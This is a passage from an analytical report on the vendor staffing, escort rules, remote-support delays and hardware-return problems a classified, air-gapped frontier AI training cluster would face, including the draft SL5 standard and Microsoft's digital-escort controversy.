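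A vendor with thousands of clearable engineers could still have nobody to send for several specialities, because a shortage would arise in small teams. If five people understand each of the 20 specialities well enough to fix a hard fault, and each has a 40% chance of being an American citizen who could get a clearance and would agree to apply, the chance that a team has at least two such people is 66%. About seven of the 20 specialities would then have fewer than two. With ten people in each team, the chance rises to 95%, and only about one speciality would have fewer than two. The 40% and the team sizes are invented for illustration. In reality the citizens would be spread unevenly, and a team based in Yokneam might have none.

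Using the laboratory's own staff presents the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's certified H-1B applications more than tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's rose from about 10 to nearly 60. These numbers are small, but the applications are presumably for specialists, some of whom may be the engineers a classified laboratory would want to take over work from its vendors.

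### Who already holds clearances

Job advertisements are the best public evidence that vendors have cleared staff, though they show vacancies, not headcounts. Nvidia's *Senior Solutions Architect, Intelligence Community* (2025) offered $184,000 to $287,500 a year, plus shares, for someone with at least eight years of experience supporting intelligence agencies. It did not list a clearance as a requirement, but it is hard to see how anyone could do that work for eight years without one. A more recent Nvidia advertisement sought an architect who could guide federal customers through AI clusters in air-gapped SCIFs. Nvidia therefore very probably has some cleared customer-facing engineers, but the advertisements don't show whether it has 50 or 500.

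It also does not establish that they could start or repair a frontier cluster. The intelligence job is largely explaining NVIDIA's products, building pilot projects with customers and coordinating engineers elsewhere when problems come up. It involves up to 20% travel, which would not cover a permanent post at a site. Other NVIDIA solution architects do help developers of large models optimise their training, according to the annual report, so the company has the skill. But few of the architects who know frontier training may be cleared. If so, the quickest remedy would be to clear some of them.

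HPE is in a better position, at least in one line of business, because it built Crossroads and is building Mission. It should therefore have Q-cleared people who have kept very large machines running. Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the racks in commercial AI clusters, but that doesn't show that either has cleared staff. The same applies to AMD, Broadcom and Arista, though all five might have such staff through other government business.

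Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has openly built a cleared workforce. In 2026 it advertised for an architect to work with intelligence agencies. Applicants needed to have a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information (TS/SCI) and to have passed a polygraph, and the person hired had to accept a further clearance for each agency served. In 2025 AWS sought a cleared specialist in high-performance computing. A third post was open to citizens able to "obtain and maintain" a clearance, which suggests that AWS is willing to hire people first and get them cleared later.

 

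Defence contractors are looking for similar people. An advertisement on ClearanceJobs offers work in Bethesda, Maryland, designing and tuning clusters of NVIDIA GPUs. Applicants need an active TS/SCI clearance, American citizenship and six years of experience with a bachelor's degree, or nine without one. The contractor Base-2 Solutions advertised nearly the same job in the same place, but asked for ten years of experience and offered employees up to $10,000 for referring a successful candidate. The two descriptions share so much wording that they may be for the same vacancy, so they are poor evidence of how many such jobs exist. They do confirm that customers with classified GPU clusters hire contractors to run them, which reduces the work vendors have to do.

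Premise 4 is probably false for technicians, because contractors can supply cleared ones too. For customer-facing engineers, it is true only if the programme starts too late.

### Other classified projects

A classified frontier laboratory would compete with other customers for cleared engineers. The largest known competing project is a plan by AWS and NVIDIA to put 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for the American government (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). It is for agencies that work at Impact Level 6 and above. Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. The government's GPUs are about 5% of the 2 million in AWS's overall expansion in 2027 and 2028.

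Those 100,000 GPUs would need the same 74 people as the middle case above if they were all at one site. Splitting them across five sites would barely change the number of technicians needed, because the number of failures would stay the same. But if each site kept two customer-facing posts filled day and night, customer-facing engineers would rise from 10 to 50. AWS and NVIDIA have not said how many sites there will be. Many of the staff would be Amazon's own, so the two programmes would compete most for NVIDIA's specialists, whom both would call about the same GPUs.

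AWS's Secret Cloud for Industry could raise or lower demand for cleared engineers. The service lets defence contractors run their own classified work on AWS's infrastructure. AWS launched it in June 2026, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Northrop Grumman is the first to use it. Until now, as Amazon points out, contractors have had to build and maintain separate systems for this work, and each system needs its own support. Moving them to a shared cloud could free some cleared engineers, but it could also encourage contractors to run AI jobs they would never have bought hardware for.

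In the same announcement, Amazon committed $1 billion to an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, but it did not describe these engineers as cleared or as people who repair clusters. They build AI applications for clients such as the NBA and NFL.

CoreWeave's plan with Leidos is vaguer, because the companies did not specify who would employ the people who repair the GPUs. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres, while Leidos would handle accreditation support, cyber operations and delivery to the agencies (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos has more than 50,000 employees and long experience of government work, so it could probably supply cleared technicians, but it does not make the hardware. The amount of hardware depends on what the agencies need and what Congress pays for. The Next Web expects it to be tiny compared with CoreWeave's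 commercial business, which already uses more than a gigawatt of power.

Mission may compete for cleared engineers more directly than its size suggests. It uses the Vera Rubin generation and arrives in 2027 and 2028, when AWS also plans to install its government GPUs. If a classified laboratory bought the same generation, all three would encounter its early faults at the same time. They would also benefit from each other's fixes, at least where the rules let NVIDIA share them, and new firmware for one customer could spare the others an engineer's visit.

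These announcements don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or other AI companies have put their own cleared engineers on classified networks. Such engineers would be valuable for triage, but they would not know how a network card works internally. Amazon offers frontier models to the national laboratories and has built a cloud for the nuclear weapons agency's Secret and Restricted Data. This is only weak evidence that the models' developers have cleared staff on those networks, because a cloud company's staff can run a finished model without the developer present.

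### Whether money and time would close the gap

Money should not be a serious obstacle for most of the posts. If all 210 people in the five-site case earned the top of NVIDIA's advertised range, their salaries would come to about $60 million a year, compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo's plan for secure data centres would cost. The 210 people would also be under 4% of the 6,000 that NVIDIA took on in fiscal 2026.

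A planned programme should also have time to clear engineers. Los Alamos expected to sign its contract in the third quarter of 2025 and receive the machine in the first quarter of 2027, a gap of about 18 months, which is twice the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. If its secure rooms took a year or more to build and accredit, a classified laboratory could hardly match the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus, which would be too short to clear anyone. The vendor's engineers could go through clearance during construction. By 2028, AWS's government project should also have given more cleared people experience with large GPU clusters.

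Low turnover strengthens this case, because a vendor that clears a good engineer can expect to keep that person for years. It also makes such engineers harder for others to hire. At NVIDIA's turnover rate of 3.7%, about 1,550 people leave each year, across all types of jobs and 38 countries. A contractor looking among them for an American who had written network firmware might find a few or none.

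New employees cannot quickly replace such a person either. A new member of a firmware team can read the code, but the designer also remembers which alternatives the team rejected and which odd behaviour it decided to tolerate. Part of that knowledge goes out of date with each generation of hardware, so a newcomer who spent two years learning one product might become useful just as the laboratory replaced it. On-site work also takes the designer away from other projects, and an engineer halfway through designing the next network chip may be worth more to NVIDIA on that project than at any one customer's site, whatever that customer pays.

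A patient government could get around this by placing clearable citizens on the design teams at the start of a new hardware generation. NVIDIA would have to do some of the work in America that it now does in Yokneam, or at least pair the teams there with American ones. It would probably need a government contract to justify choosing people by citizenship, because American law generally forbids employers to do so otherwise. The benefit would arrive with the hardware, several years after the decision, so this could help a programme that began in the 2030s much more than one that wanted SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

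The optimistic case is therefore convincing for technicians and customer-facing engineers, who make up 170 of the 210 people in the five-site estimate, but much weaker for the remaining 40. How much those 40 matter depends on how often fixing a fault requires the faulty component's designer to see the classified machine. Google's engineers repaired the TPU compiler from a short program that Anthropic sent them, and none of them needed a clearance. If most hard faults can be sent out of the site in that form, a programme could manage with very few cleared designers. If they can't, one missing specialist could leave every machine with the same bug waiting for a fix, however many technicians were on shift.

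## What escorted work allows and what it costs

A vendor with no cleared specialist for a fault can still send an uncleared one if the site supplies an escort. The importance of Premise 3 (that classified sites admit only cleared or escorted people) therefore depends on what a visitor can do under escort. A technician replacing a cable can do nearly all of the work, though it takes a lot of the escorts' time. When a product engineer is investigating a fault that nobody understands, the security procedure may have erased the evidence they need.

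### Who needs an escort

The main federal rule is control MA-5 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves commercial cloud services for government use, reproduces the current text in *Maintenance Personnel*. Under MA-5, a site must keep a list of authorised maintenance staff or companies, and check that anyone who works without an escort has the required access authorisations. It must also name employees who have the authorisations and the technical competence to supervise everyone else.

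An extension of this control, MA-5(1), covers maintenance staff who lack clearances or are not US citizens. Their escorts must be fully cleared, authorised and technically qualified. Before work starts, the site must sanitise all volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and remove or disconnect all drives and secure them. If a component cannot be sanitised, removed or disconnected, the site needs alternative controls. FedRAMP's Class C baseline requires the escort but does not require the site to clear data. A classified site would be unwise to assume it can skip that step.

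The Defense Department's older control, PRMP-2, also had a technical requirement. According to STIG Viewer's *PRMP-2 Maintenance Personnel*, an uncleared worker on a classified system needed a "fully cleared and technically qualified escort" who monitored the work and recorded it in a log. Neither control defines "technically qualified". Guidance on an earlier version of MA-5, in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel*, ties the supervisor's competence to the maintenance being done, so a person qualified to supervise a cable replacement may not be qualified to supervise a firmware repair.

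Escorts can't easily supervise work on the most difficult faults. To judge every command a firmware designer types, an escort would need to know almost as much as the designer, and a site that employed someone with that knowledge would have little need for the visit. A less expert escort can see that the designer changed a file but can't tell whether the change is a repair or a back door. Microsoft's remote "digital escorts" had the same weakness.

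A clearance does not always remove the need for an escort. Under PRMP-2, cleared maintenance staff still needed one unless they had authorised access to both the computing facility and the particular system. PRMP-2 set no technical standard for that escort, so a guard might have been enough. NIST's current rule is stricter and calls for a technically competent supervisor whenever the worker lacks a required access authorisation. The rule would cover an engineer who has a Top Secret clearance but has not yet been admitted to the programme.

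The site might have to sanitise memory before an engineer with a clearance from another project can start work. MA-5(1) begins by referring to people without clearances or citizenship, but its requirement to sanitise memory also covers people without access authorisations or formal approvals. On a strict reading, the engineer could face much the same restrictions as an uncleared colleague, but would have a shorter path to full access.

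### What happens during a visit

A site must know in advance if a vendor is sending an uncleared network specialist to work on a classified cluster that has become slow. The *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), the Defense Department's current rulebook for its most restricted programmes, has separate procedures for advance notice, identity checks, escorts and visitor records. Under it, a programme manager can't waive a rule just because a fault is urgent. A request for an exception must include a risk assessment and the operational need, and it goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who may delegate the decision.

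Finding an escort can add to the wait. Under one nuclear plant's procedure, published by the NRC (the American nuclear regulator), anyone who wants an escort from the security staff must give three days' notice and will get one only if someone is available. Three days hardly matter for a planned upgrade, but a 100,000-GPU cluster with 47 interruptions a day would have about 140 in that time, and each restart might move the job to different machines and hide the fault.

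At the entrance, the specialist shows identification and hands over any phone and laptop. Guards may also search bags. eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, part of the federal rulebook for contractors, requires a company to post notices that people entering or leaving are subject to inspection, but lets it choose whom to search by random sampling. The search should therefore take little time.

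Working without the laptop is more serious. It may contain the specialist's diagnostic tools and notes on similar faults, and the specialist normally uses it to reach colleagues who know other parts of the product. In Batam, such colleagues were testing fixes for a network delay within hours. An escorted visitor might have to leave the room to ask each question, and could tell colleagues only what the site was willing to release. A cleared visitor has the same difficulty, because the contractor rules prohibit discussing classified information over an unsecured telephone. The site can keep approved copies of the vendor's tools and manuals on its own computers, but someone has to keep them up to date.

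Next, the site hides or removes anything the visitor isn't allowed to see. STIG Viewer's guidance on PRMP-2 calls for clearing all classified material from the workspace before the escorted person enters. Staff can cover a screen in seconds, but data on a cluster is harder to clear. A GPU may hold part of the model, the server's main memory may hold training data, and the drives may hold checkpoints.

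Clearing the data from a single broken server barely affects the training job, which is usually running elsewhere by then, but it can destroy evidence of the fault. When a process hangs, the record of what it was waiting for is in memory, and a restart erases that record. The site's own staff could copy the memory first, but the copy would be as classified as the original, so the visitor could not read it.

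For a network fault, the site must also decide how much of the machine to clear. Staff can isolate a single switch for the specialist to examine. But if the specialist needs to watch 100,000 GPUs exchange data, a literal reading of MA-5(1) would mean stopping the job and clearing the whole cluster, which would also stop the traffic that was slowing the job. A sensible site would probably use the alternative controls and run a public model while the specialist watched, though this works only if the public model triggers the same fault.

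The specialist uses the site's equipment while the escort watches. The specialist may need privileged access, meaning the power to change settings that ordinary users cannot. A conscientious escort will want an explanation of each unfamiliar command. If 100 commands each take a minute to explain, that adds an hour and 40 minutes.

Keeping the written record takes less time. PRMP-2's maintenance log had to include the visitor's identity, employer and clearance level, the part of the system involved, the escort's name, the start and stop times, and a summary of the work. Investigators can use such a log if something later goes wrong, but it would not help an engineer diagnose the fault, since a summary leaves out most of the measurements.

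Taking those measurements out of the building requires a separate procedure. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, only designated data transfer agents may copy data from a contractor's classified system to removable media, and only the system's security manager or a delegate may enable the permissions to do so. If the data is going to a less classified system, two authorised people must be physically present for the whole transfer. They must also be sure that the file contains nothing too sensitive for that system, which is difficult with a network trace because it may reveal the structure of a training job. If the file is still Top Secret, the company needs written authorisation from the contracting agency to transmit it off site.

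Even a cleared engineer's notebook can count as classified working papers, which the contractor must date, mark, and destroy once nobody needs them. Vendor engineers at a commercial site can send a trace to a network card's designer and keep working while they wait for an answer, but at a classified site they may have to leave with a verbal description and come back if the designer wants another measurement.

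### What the draft SL5 standard adds

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) applies similar restrictions to private laboratories. All equipment on the protected network sits in hardened rooms called "Red Zones". Someone with SenL-5, the top tier of private vetting, must continuously escort any vendor employee who lacks it, and the site must log everything the visitor does. Visitors enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in these rooms, so the visitor can't show a faulty part to a colleague over a video link.

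Two authorised people must be present at all times, even if neither is a visitor. An engineer with SenL-5 no longer needs an escort but still can't work alone. The engineer would presumably count as one of the two, freeing one member of the site's staff. Two vendor engineers with SenL-5 could accompany each other.

The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use, with techniques such as radiography and electrical testing. A technician would have to wait for a replacement network card to be inspected before installing it, although the site could avoid this delay by keeping inspected spares. Systems that process the protected models also need shielded racks, and their accelerators need tamper protection that may erase data when it detects interference. Technicians would have to know how to open the equipment without triggering this protection.

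The strictest rules apply inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the most protected models. Those models are trained, fine-tuned and run only there. Software must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run, and the draft prohibits interactive coding environments. The accelerators themselves must reject unsigned code, including the small programs that carry out individual operations, and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

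Vendor engineers usually find a difficult fault by taking a measurement, making a change and running the job again, as NVIDIA's engineers did with the slow GB300 cluster. Suppose an engineer needs ten successive changes to a program and each test takes half an hour, or five hours in total at a commercial site. If testing and signing each version takes one working day, the investigation takes more than two working weeks. Clearing the engineer does not shorten it, because the rule applies to the code rather than the person.

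The delay is sometimes avoidable. The engineer could have several versions signed together if the choice of the next test didn't depend on the last result. A signed diagnostic program could already include many options, and some settings may not count as code. The number of network queues, which caused the problem in the GB300 case, is an ordinary setting, so an authorised operator might be able to change it without a new signature. The draft does not define the boundary between a setting and a program.

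Outside the enclaves, the protected network allows rapid prototyping, including with code that humans have not fully reviewed. If engineers could reproduce a fault there, on machines without the protected models, they could investigate it at closer to normal speed. But the largest training runs would be inside an enclave, so a fault that appears only at full scale might not occur anywhere else.

The draft also makes diagnostic data harder to collect. It requires accelerators to block the host server from reading memory that contains sensitive data, so debugging tools on the host can no longer inspect that memory. This protects the model from a visitor with administrator rights, but it hampers a fully vetted engineer just as much.

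Limits on outbound data also make it hard to send performance recordings to the vendor. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, so that a thief could not copy a model out in any useful time. The cap relies on models being much larger than the results that need to leave, but a full set of recordings may be larger than the model. If each of 100,000 GPUs produced a 100-megabyte recording, the total would be 10 terabytes, while a model with two trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The laboratory would have to move the recordings on encrypted drives, or analyse them inside the enclave and send out a summary, whose author would have to guess which details the vendor will need.

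### How many escorts a site needs

Suppose that a site's own technicians handle most repairs, but that 12 tasks a day need an escorted visitor for three hours each. With two escorts for every visitor, the requirement is:

- Escort time: 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 hours a day, or 504 hours a week
- People: 504 ÷ 36 productive hours a week = 14

With one escort per visitor, the time falls to 36 hours a day and the number of people to seven. The draft SL5 standard could allow either arrangement. It requires one SenL-5 holder as escort and two authorised people present, so the second could be an employee already working in the room. The standard doesn't specify how close that person must be to the visitor. In a hall with hundreds of racks, an employee at the far end could hardly see what the visitor was typing.

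Both figures assume that the tasks never bunch together. On average, 1.5 tasks are under way (36 hours of work spread over 24). If requests came at random and nobody had to wait, three or more tasks would overlap about 19% of the time, and four or more about 7%. The site must therefore employ extra escorts or make some visitors wait.

| Arrangement | Escort hours a day | Full-time people |
| --- | --- | --- |
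| One escort per task, no idle time | 36 | 7 |
| Two escorts per task, no idle time | 72 | 14 |
| Two pairs always on duty | 96 | 19 |
| Three pairs always on duty | 144 | 28 |

Even 14 people is more than the ten customer-facing vendor engineers in the middle estimate for the whole site. Each escort would also need the highest level of vetting and, under NIST's rule, would have to understand the work. People with those qualifications could be diagnosing faults themselves instead. The site could schedule planned work for quiet hours, but not the repair of a failure that is holding up the training run.

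One escort could sometimes watch several visitors. The NRC's plant procedure normally allows five visitors per escort in vital areas and ten elsewhere. Sharing an escort might work for technicians replacing cables in the same row of racks, but not for two engineers using administrator rights on different machines.

According to the same procedure, the risk of inadequate visitor control rises significantly if escorts also oversee the task, which supports having two escorts. Yet under MA-5, the escort should supervise both the work and the visitor. Two escorts could divide these duties, with an engineer following the commands and a second person watching where the visitor goes and what the visitor touches. Only the engineer would then need deep technical knowledge.

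Escorting every field technician at a 100,000-GPU cluster would take 24 more full-time posts than clearing them. The earlier middle estimate for a cluster of that size was 24 technicians, for 120 hours of repairs a day. If none were cleared and each had two escorts, the site would need another 47 people, or 71 in total. Cleared technicians working in pairs could do the same repairs with 47 people, which is still about twice as many as the site would need without the two-person rule.

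A programme could easily provide escorts for product engineers. If each of the estimated 12 to 21 weeks of these engineers' work a year involved 40 hours on site with two escorts, the escorts would work a total of 960 to 1,680 hours a year, less than one full-time person. It is much less certain that an engineer could solve the fault under escort.

### Three tasks compared

Replacing a cable suits escorted work well. The technician needs only the cable's location and the right part, and the site can take the affected server out of use first. An escort with modest training can check that the technician unplugs the correct cable and leaves no unfamiliar device behind. Site staff then run a link test and tell the technician whether it passed. The technician doesn't need to see the training job, and withholding it loses little diagnostic information because the fault is already known.

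However, a few minutes' work on a cable could take up an hour or more of two escorts' time, because the site must also admit the visitor, prepare the area and see the visitor out. Since the work is simple, the site would do better to train its own staff to do it and reserve escorted visits for unusual jobs or busy periods.

A firmware update can also work under escort if it goes to plan. The vendor can send the signed package ahead so the site can examine it and load it from its own equipment. The update normally requires power cycles anyway, so clearing the server first is less disruptive than it would be during a running job. The escort can follow the published order and check version numbers at each stage.

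A valid signature proves that the package came from the holder of the manufacturer's signing key, but not that the code is harmless. If a hostile vendor employee got a malicious firmware change signed, the installation would look normal to the escort. NIST's catalogue includes assessing components before an update, which is more likely to find the change than supervision at the rack.

The visit becomes less useful if the update fails. The designer may want to load a version of the firmware that records extra information, but inside an enclave this version also needs testing and the manufacturer's signature. The designer has to wait for each new version, and the escorts may have to come back. It could be quicker for the designer to stay at the vendor's office and prepare signed versions while site staff install them.

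An unexplained network slowdown is the least suitable of the three for escorted work. Meta's engineers had reason to look at traffic between buildings, server activity and the timing of the training job before they traced the slowdown in their 8,000-GPU job. An uncleared visitor could see very little of that during a classified run. Taking the classified work off the cluster before the visit would also remove the conditions that caused the slowdown.

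The site could try to recreate the problem with a public model that sends messages of the same sizes in the same order, though that pattern might be secret. If the slowdown appeared, an escorted specialist could investigate it almost normally. Otherwise, the site would need a specialist with access to the real job. In an SL5 enclave, even that specialist would have to wait for a signature on each new piece of code.

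## What remote-only support loses

A firmware designer who can't usefully visit a classified site can still help from the vendor's office. How well this works depends on what information leaves the site and how long that takes. An air gap rules out the quickest kind of remote support and slows the others.

### Four forms of remote support

| Arrangement | How it works | Across an air gap | What the expert learns |
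| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct remote session | The expert logs in and types commands | Impossible from outside | Everything the account can view |
| Relayed remote support | The expert tells an authorised operator what to type | Possible without a shared screen | Whatever the operator may describe |
| Reviewed logs | Site staff check records of the fault and carry them out | Possible | Whatever the reviewers release |
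| Reproduction elsewhere | The laboratory recreates the fault on an unclassified cluster | Possible if the fault occurs there | Everything about the test machine, little about the secret job |

A direct session lets the expert notice things that nobody thought to mention. The government could preserve some of that ability by letting vendor engineers log in over a classified network from a second secure building. But the engineers would still need clearances and the building would need accreditation, so this would mainly save travel.

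Relayed support can be nearly as good as a direct session at a commercial site, because the operator can share a screen. An operator at an air-gapped site would have to leave the room, telephone the vendor and describe the fault in terms the security officer had approved. The operator could tell more to a cleared expert who had a secure telephone.

Logs give the expert time to study a fault and show it to colleagues. But they contain only what someone chose to record, so a missing measurement means another request and another review. Even a reviewed log can leak secrets, because diagnostic records often contain system configurations, network architecture and performance metrics. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) lists all three among the technical details a person could derive from a Pentagon cloud system.

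Reproducing the fault on an unclassified machine gives the expert the most freedom. Google's engineers did this with the TPU compiler bug, using a short program from Anthropic. But someone inside the laboratory must first understand the fault well enough to recreate it without the secret model.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of relayed support is Microsoft's. For nearly a decade, cleared American workers known as "digital escorts" entered commands on Defense Department cloud systems for Microsoft engineers abroad, some of them in China. The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive information just below the classified level. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica exposed the practice in July 2025.

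The Defense Department required people who handled this information to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the officials had raised the possibility of hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud. Crowley thought this would make the service too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy recalled opposing the use of escorts as too risky. Microsoft began using them around June 2016, when it won federal approval to handle highly sensitive data.

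In a typical session, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a support task, and an escort picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the federal system with limited inspection. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these interactions each month.

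Insight Global advertised the escort job at $18 to $28 an hour. At 2,080 hours a year, $18 an hour is about $37,000, a fifth of the lowest salary NVIDIA offered its architect for intelligence agencies. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and some technical skills were only "nice to have". Many escorts were former military personnel who already had clearances. One said the escorts trusted that the engineers' commands were harmless but "we really can't tell". The same escort said experience did not help much because the tasks varied so widely. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" were malicious, an escort would have no way of knowing.

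Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts had the appropriate clearances and specific training. It said an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and automated reviews checked code for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, but conceded that escorts recorded and witnessed the work without being able to prevent harm.

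These safeguards have some value, and ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had attacked a government system. But logs are most useful after the damage is done, and Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't judge how many malicious commands it would have stopped.

Microsoft also said the government had approved the arrangement. ProPublica later obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The 125-page document had several paragraphs on "escorted access" for staff who had not passed screening. It did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that escorts could work for a staffing company. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's IT, accepted the plan, but when reporters first asked about escorts, its spokesperson could not find anyone there who had heard of them.

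DISA eventually acknowledged that the department used escorts in some unclassified environments so that industry experts could help with "advanced problem diagnosis". Erickson said that only the people who worked on Microsoft's underlying services would know how to fix them. Both statements support Premise 1, that the customer needs the vendor's own engineers, at least for the hardest faults in the vendor's software.

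### The investigation and the new rules

Three days after the first story, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the company suggested it would end China-based support there too. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use support staff in China for federal customers. Google said its public-sector business had no digital escorts and supported sensitive systems with trained staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If that is accurate, a large technology company can do this work without escorts, though Google did not say how many people it needed or what they cost.

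In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", along with an outside audit of the escort programme. A separate investigation would examine whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security, including whether they had put anything unknown in the code, according to ProPublica. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* reports that the audit would cover code from Chinese nationals. (It describes the networks as classified, which conflicts with ProPublica's more detailed account.)

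Hegseth had said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain his department's systems. But the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers who could only view a system might be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure support, depending partly on their country.

In September, the department issued new security rules that allowed only staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems and required escorts to be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology". ProPublica reported that cloud companies also had to log the identities of the escort and engineer and the engineer's country, along with the commands they ran and the settings they changed. The qualification rule addressed the main weakness of Microsoft's programme, but it made remote escorts as hard to find as technically qualified physical ones.

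In December 2025, President Trump signed a law that Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, describe as banning access by anyone based in China and other adversarial countries. According to the full story, which Asia Times republished, the other countries are Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the ban also covers indirect access.

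Published summaries differ on whom the law covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) refers to people "physically located" in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) refers to citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. A Chinese citizen at NVIDIA's headquarters in California would be barred only if citizenship is the test. NVIDIA's Israeli network engineers would be unaffected either way.

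The department's latest security guide, dated 30 June 2026, may have ruled out escorted technical support. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), the guide permits escorts only for people who need physical access and have no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery staff. Anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support must be assessed against the personnel requirements. At Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, these include a Tier 3 background investigation, which a Secret clearance also requires. Level 6, which covers classified information, also requires US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and a need-to-know.

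InfusionPoints sells help with these rules, so it has a commercial reason to read them strictly. It also says that companies can agree with the government on a plan for staff who do not yet qualify. But if its reading is right, the Pentagon went in about nine months from requiring skilled digital escorts to accepting no escorts for electronic work.

The public still does not know whether the old arrangement did any harm. ProPublica reported in a 2026 podcast episode that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The December law required Hegseth to brief Congress's defence committees on the changes by 1 June 2026, then annually for three years.

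### What carries over to an air-gapped cluster

An operator at a classified cluster could, like Microsoft's escorts, enter commands without understanding them. But the skill gap should be smaller at a frontier laboratory, which already employs engineers to run its cluster. The laboratory would also have fewer difficult requests. The earlier estimate for a 100,000-GPU cluster was 120 to 210 hard cases a year, whereas Insight Global's escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month. A laboratory could therefore have a senior engineer relay each hard case.

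Microsoft's engineers could send a command over Teams and hear the result at once, but across an air gap the result has to wait for a security review. A malicious command would also have no network connection through which to send out stolen data, although it could hide data in a log that staff later carry out of the building. It could still sabotage the machine as easily as before.

Giving foreign experts view-only access to a system would not help much either, because seeing a training job can reveal the laboratory methods that the site is trying to protect.

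The Microsoft case is also a poor guide to hardware faults and to clusters with several vendors, because Microsoft wrote and operated the cloud software its engineers were fixing. In a training cluster, the fault may come from how one company's network card, another's switch and the laboratory's secret code interact, and there may be no single outside expert who knows which questions to ask.

The new rules apply to Defense Department cloud systems, so they would not automatically bind a Department of Energy site or a private laboratory following the draft SL5 standard. But either would struggle to justify weaker rules for a frontier model than the Pentagon applies to unclassified data.

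### How eight short tests take eight days

Suppose an engineer needs to run eight 20-minute tests to find a fault, and each result determines the next test. At the machine, this takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the engineer works from the vendor's office and the site takes a day to review each result before releasing it, the reviews add eight days.

The main cost is idle accelerators. Assume that each one rents for $3 an hour. Actual prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract, and the loss changes in proportion. If the fault has stopped a job on 100,000 accelerators, the reviews cost:

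8 days × 24 hours × 100,000 × $3 = $57.6 million

The tests themselves cost $0.8 million. If the reviewers take a weekend off in the middle, the delay costs another $14.4 million.

The full loss applies only if the fault stops the whole job and the laboratory has nothing else to run.

| Effect of the fault | Cost of an eight-day delay |
| --- | --- |
| One server with eight accelerators is out of use | About $4,600 |
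| The whole cluster runs 10% slower | $5.8 million |
| The whole cluster stops | $57.6 million |

Most hardware faults leave only one server out of use once the job has restarted elsewhere, so remote diagnosis loses very little. Even a fault that affects every machine may have a workaround, as the TPU bug did.

A complete stop of eight days is 2.2% of a year. One such fault a year would hardly slow a programme, but with one a month it would lose about a quarter of its computing time. A site with new hardware might have several such faults in its first few months, when product engineers are also most in demand.

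Much of this delay comes from the review rather than the distance. If reviewers released each result within an hour, the eight steps would take less than 11 hours. Each transfer requires two people, and keeping two on duty around the clock would take about ten employees. Even if each earned $287,500, the top of NVIDIA's advertised range, their salaries would total about $2.9 million a year, which is what a stopped cluster loses in ten hours. The harder problem may be finding ten people who can judge whether a network trace is safe to release.

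The vendor can also request several tests at once. Two batches of four tests would need two reviews instead of eight, cutting the delay to two days. This works for familiar faults. With an unfamiliar one, the engineer often doesn't know which test to run next until the previous one has failed, and a mistyped command or forgotten measurement can add a day instead of 20 minutes.

### Failed parts that cannot leave

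Vendors normally replace a failed part and take the old one back. Their engineers can then test it, X-ray it or cut it open to find out why it failed. They may discover that a whole batch has bad solder joints, or that new firmware would prevent further failures. A classified site that keeps its failed parts still gets replacements, but the vendor loses this evidence.

Some vendors already sell customers the right to keep parts that may hold sensitive data and still get replacements. HPE's Defective Media Retention option covers failed drives, and a broader option covers other components that HPE designates as able to retain data, such as memory modules. Dell has similar options called Keep Your Hard Drive and Keep Your Component. These options do not help the vendor analyse the part the customer keeps. A site would also have to check whether its contract covers a complete GPU board or only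 parts that more obviously retain data.

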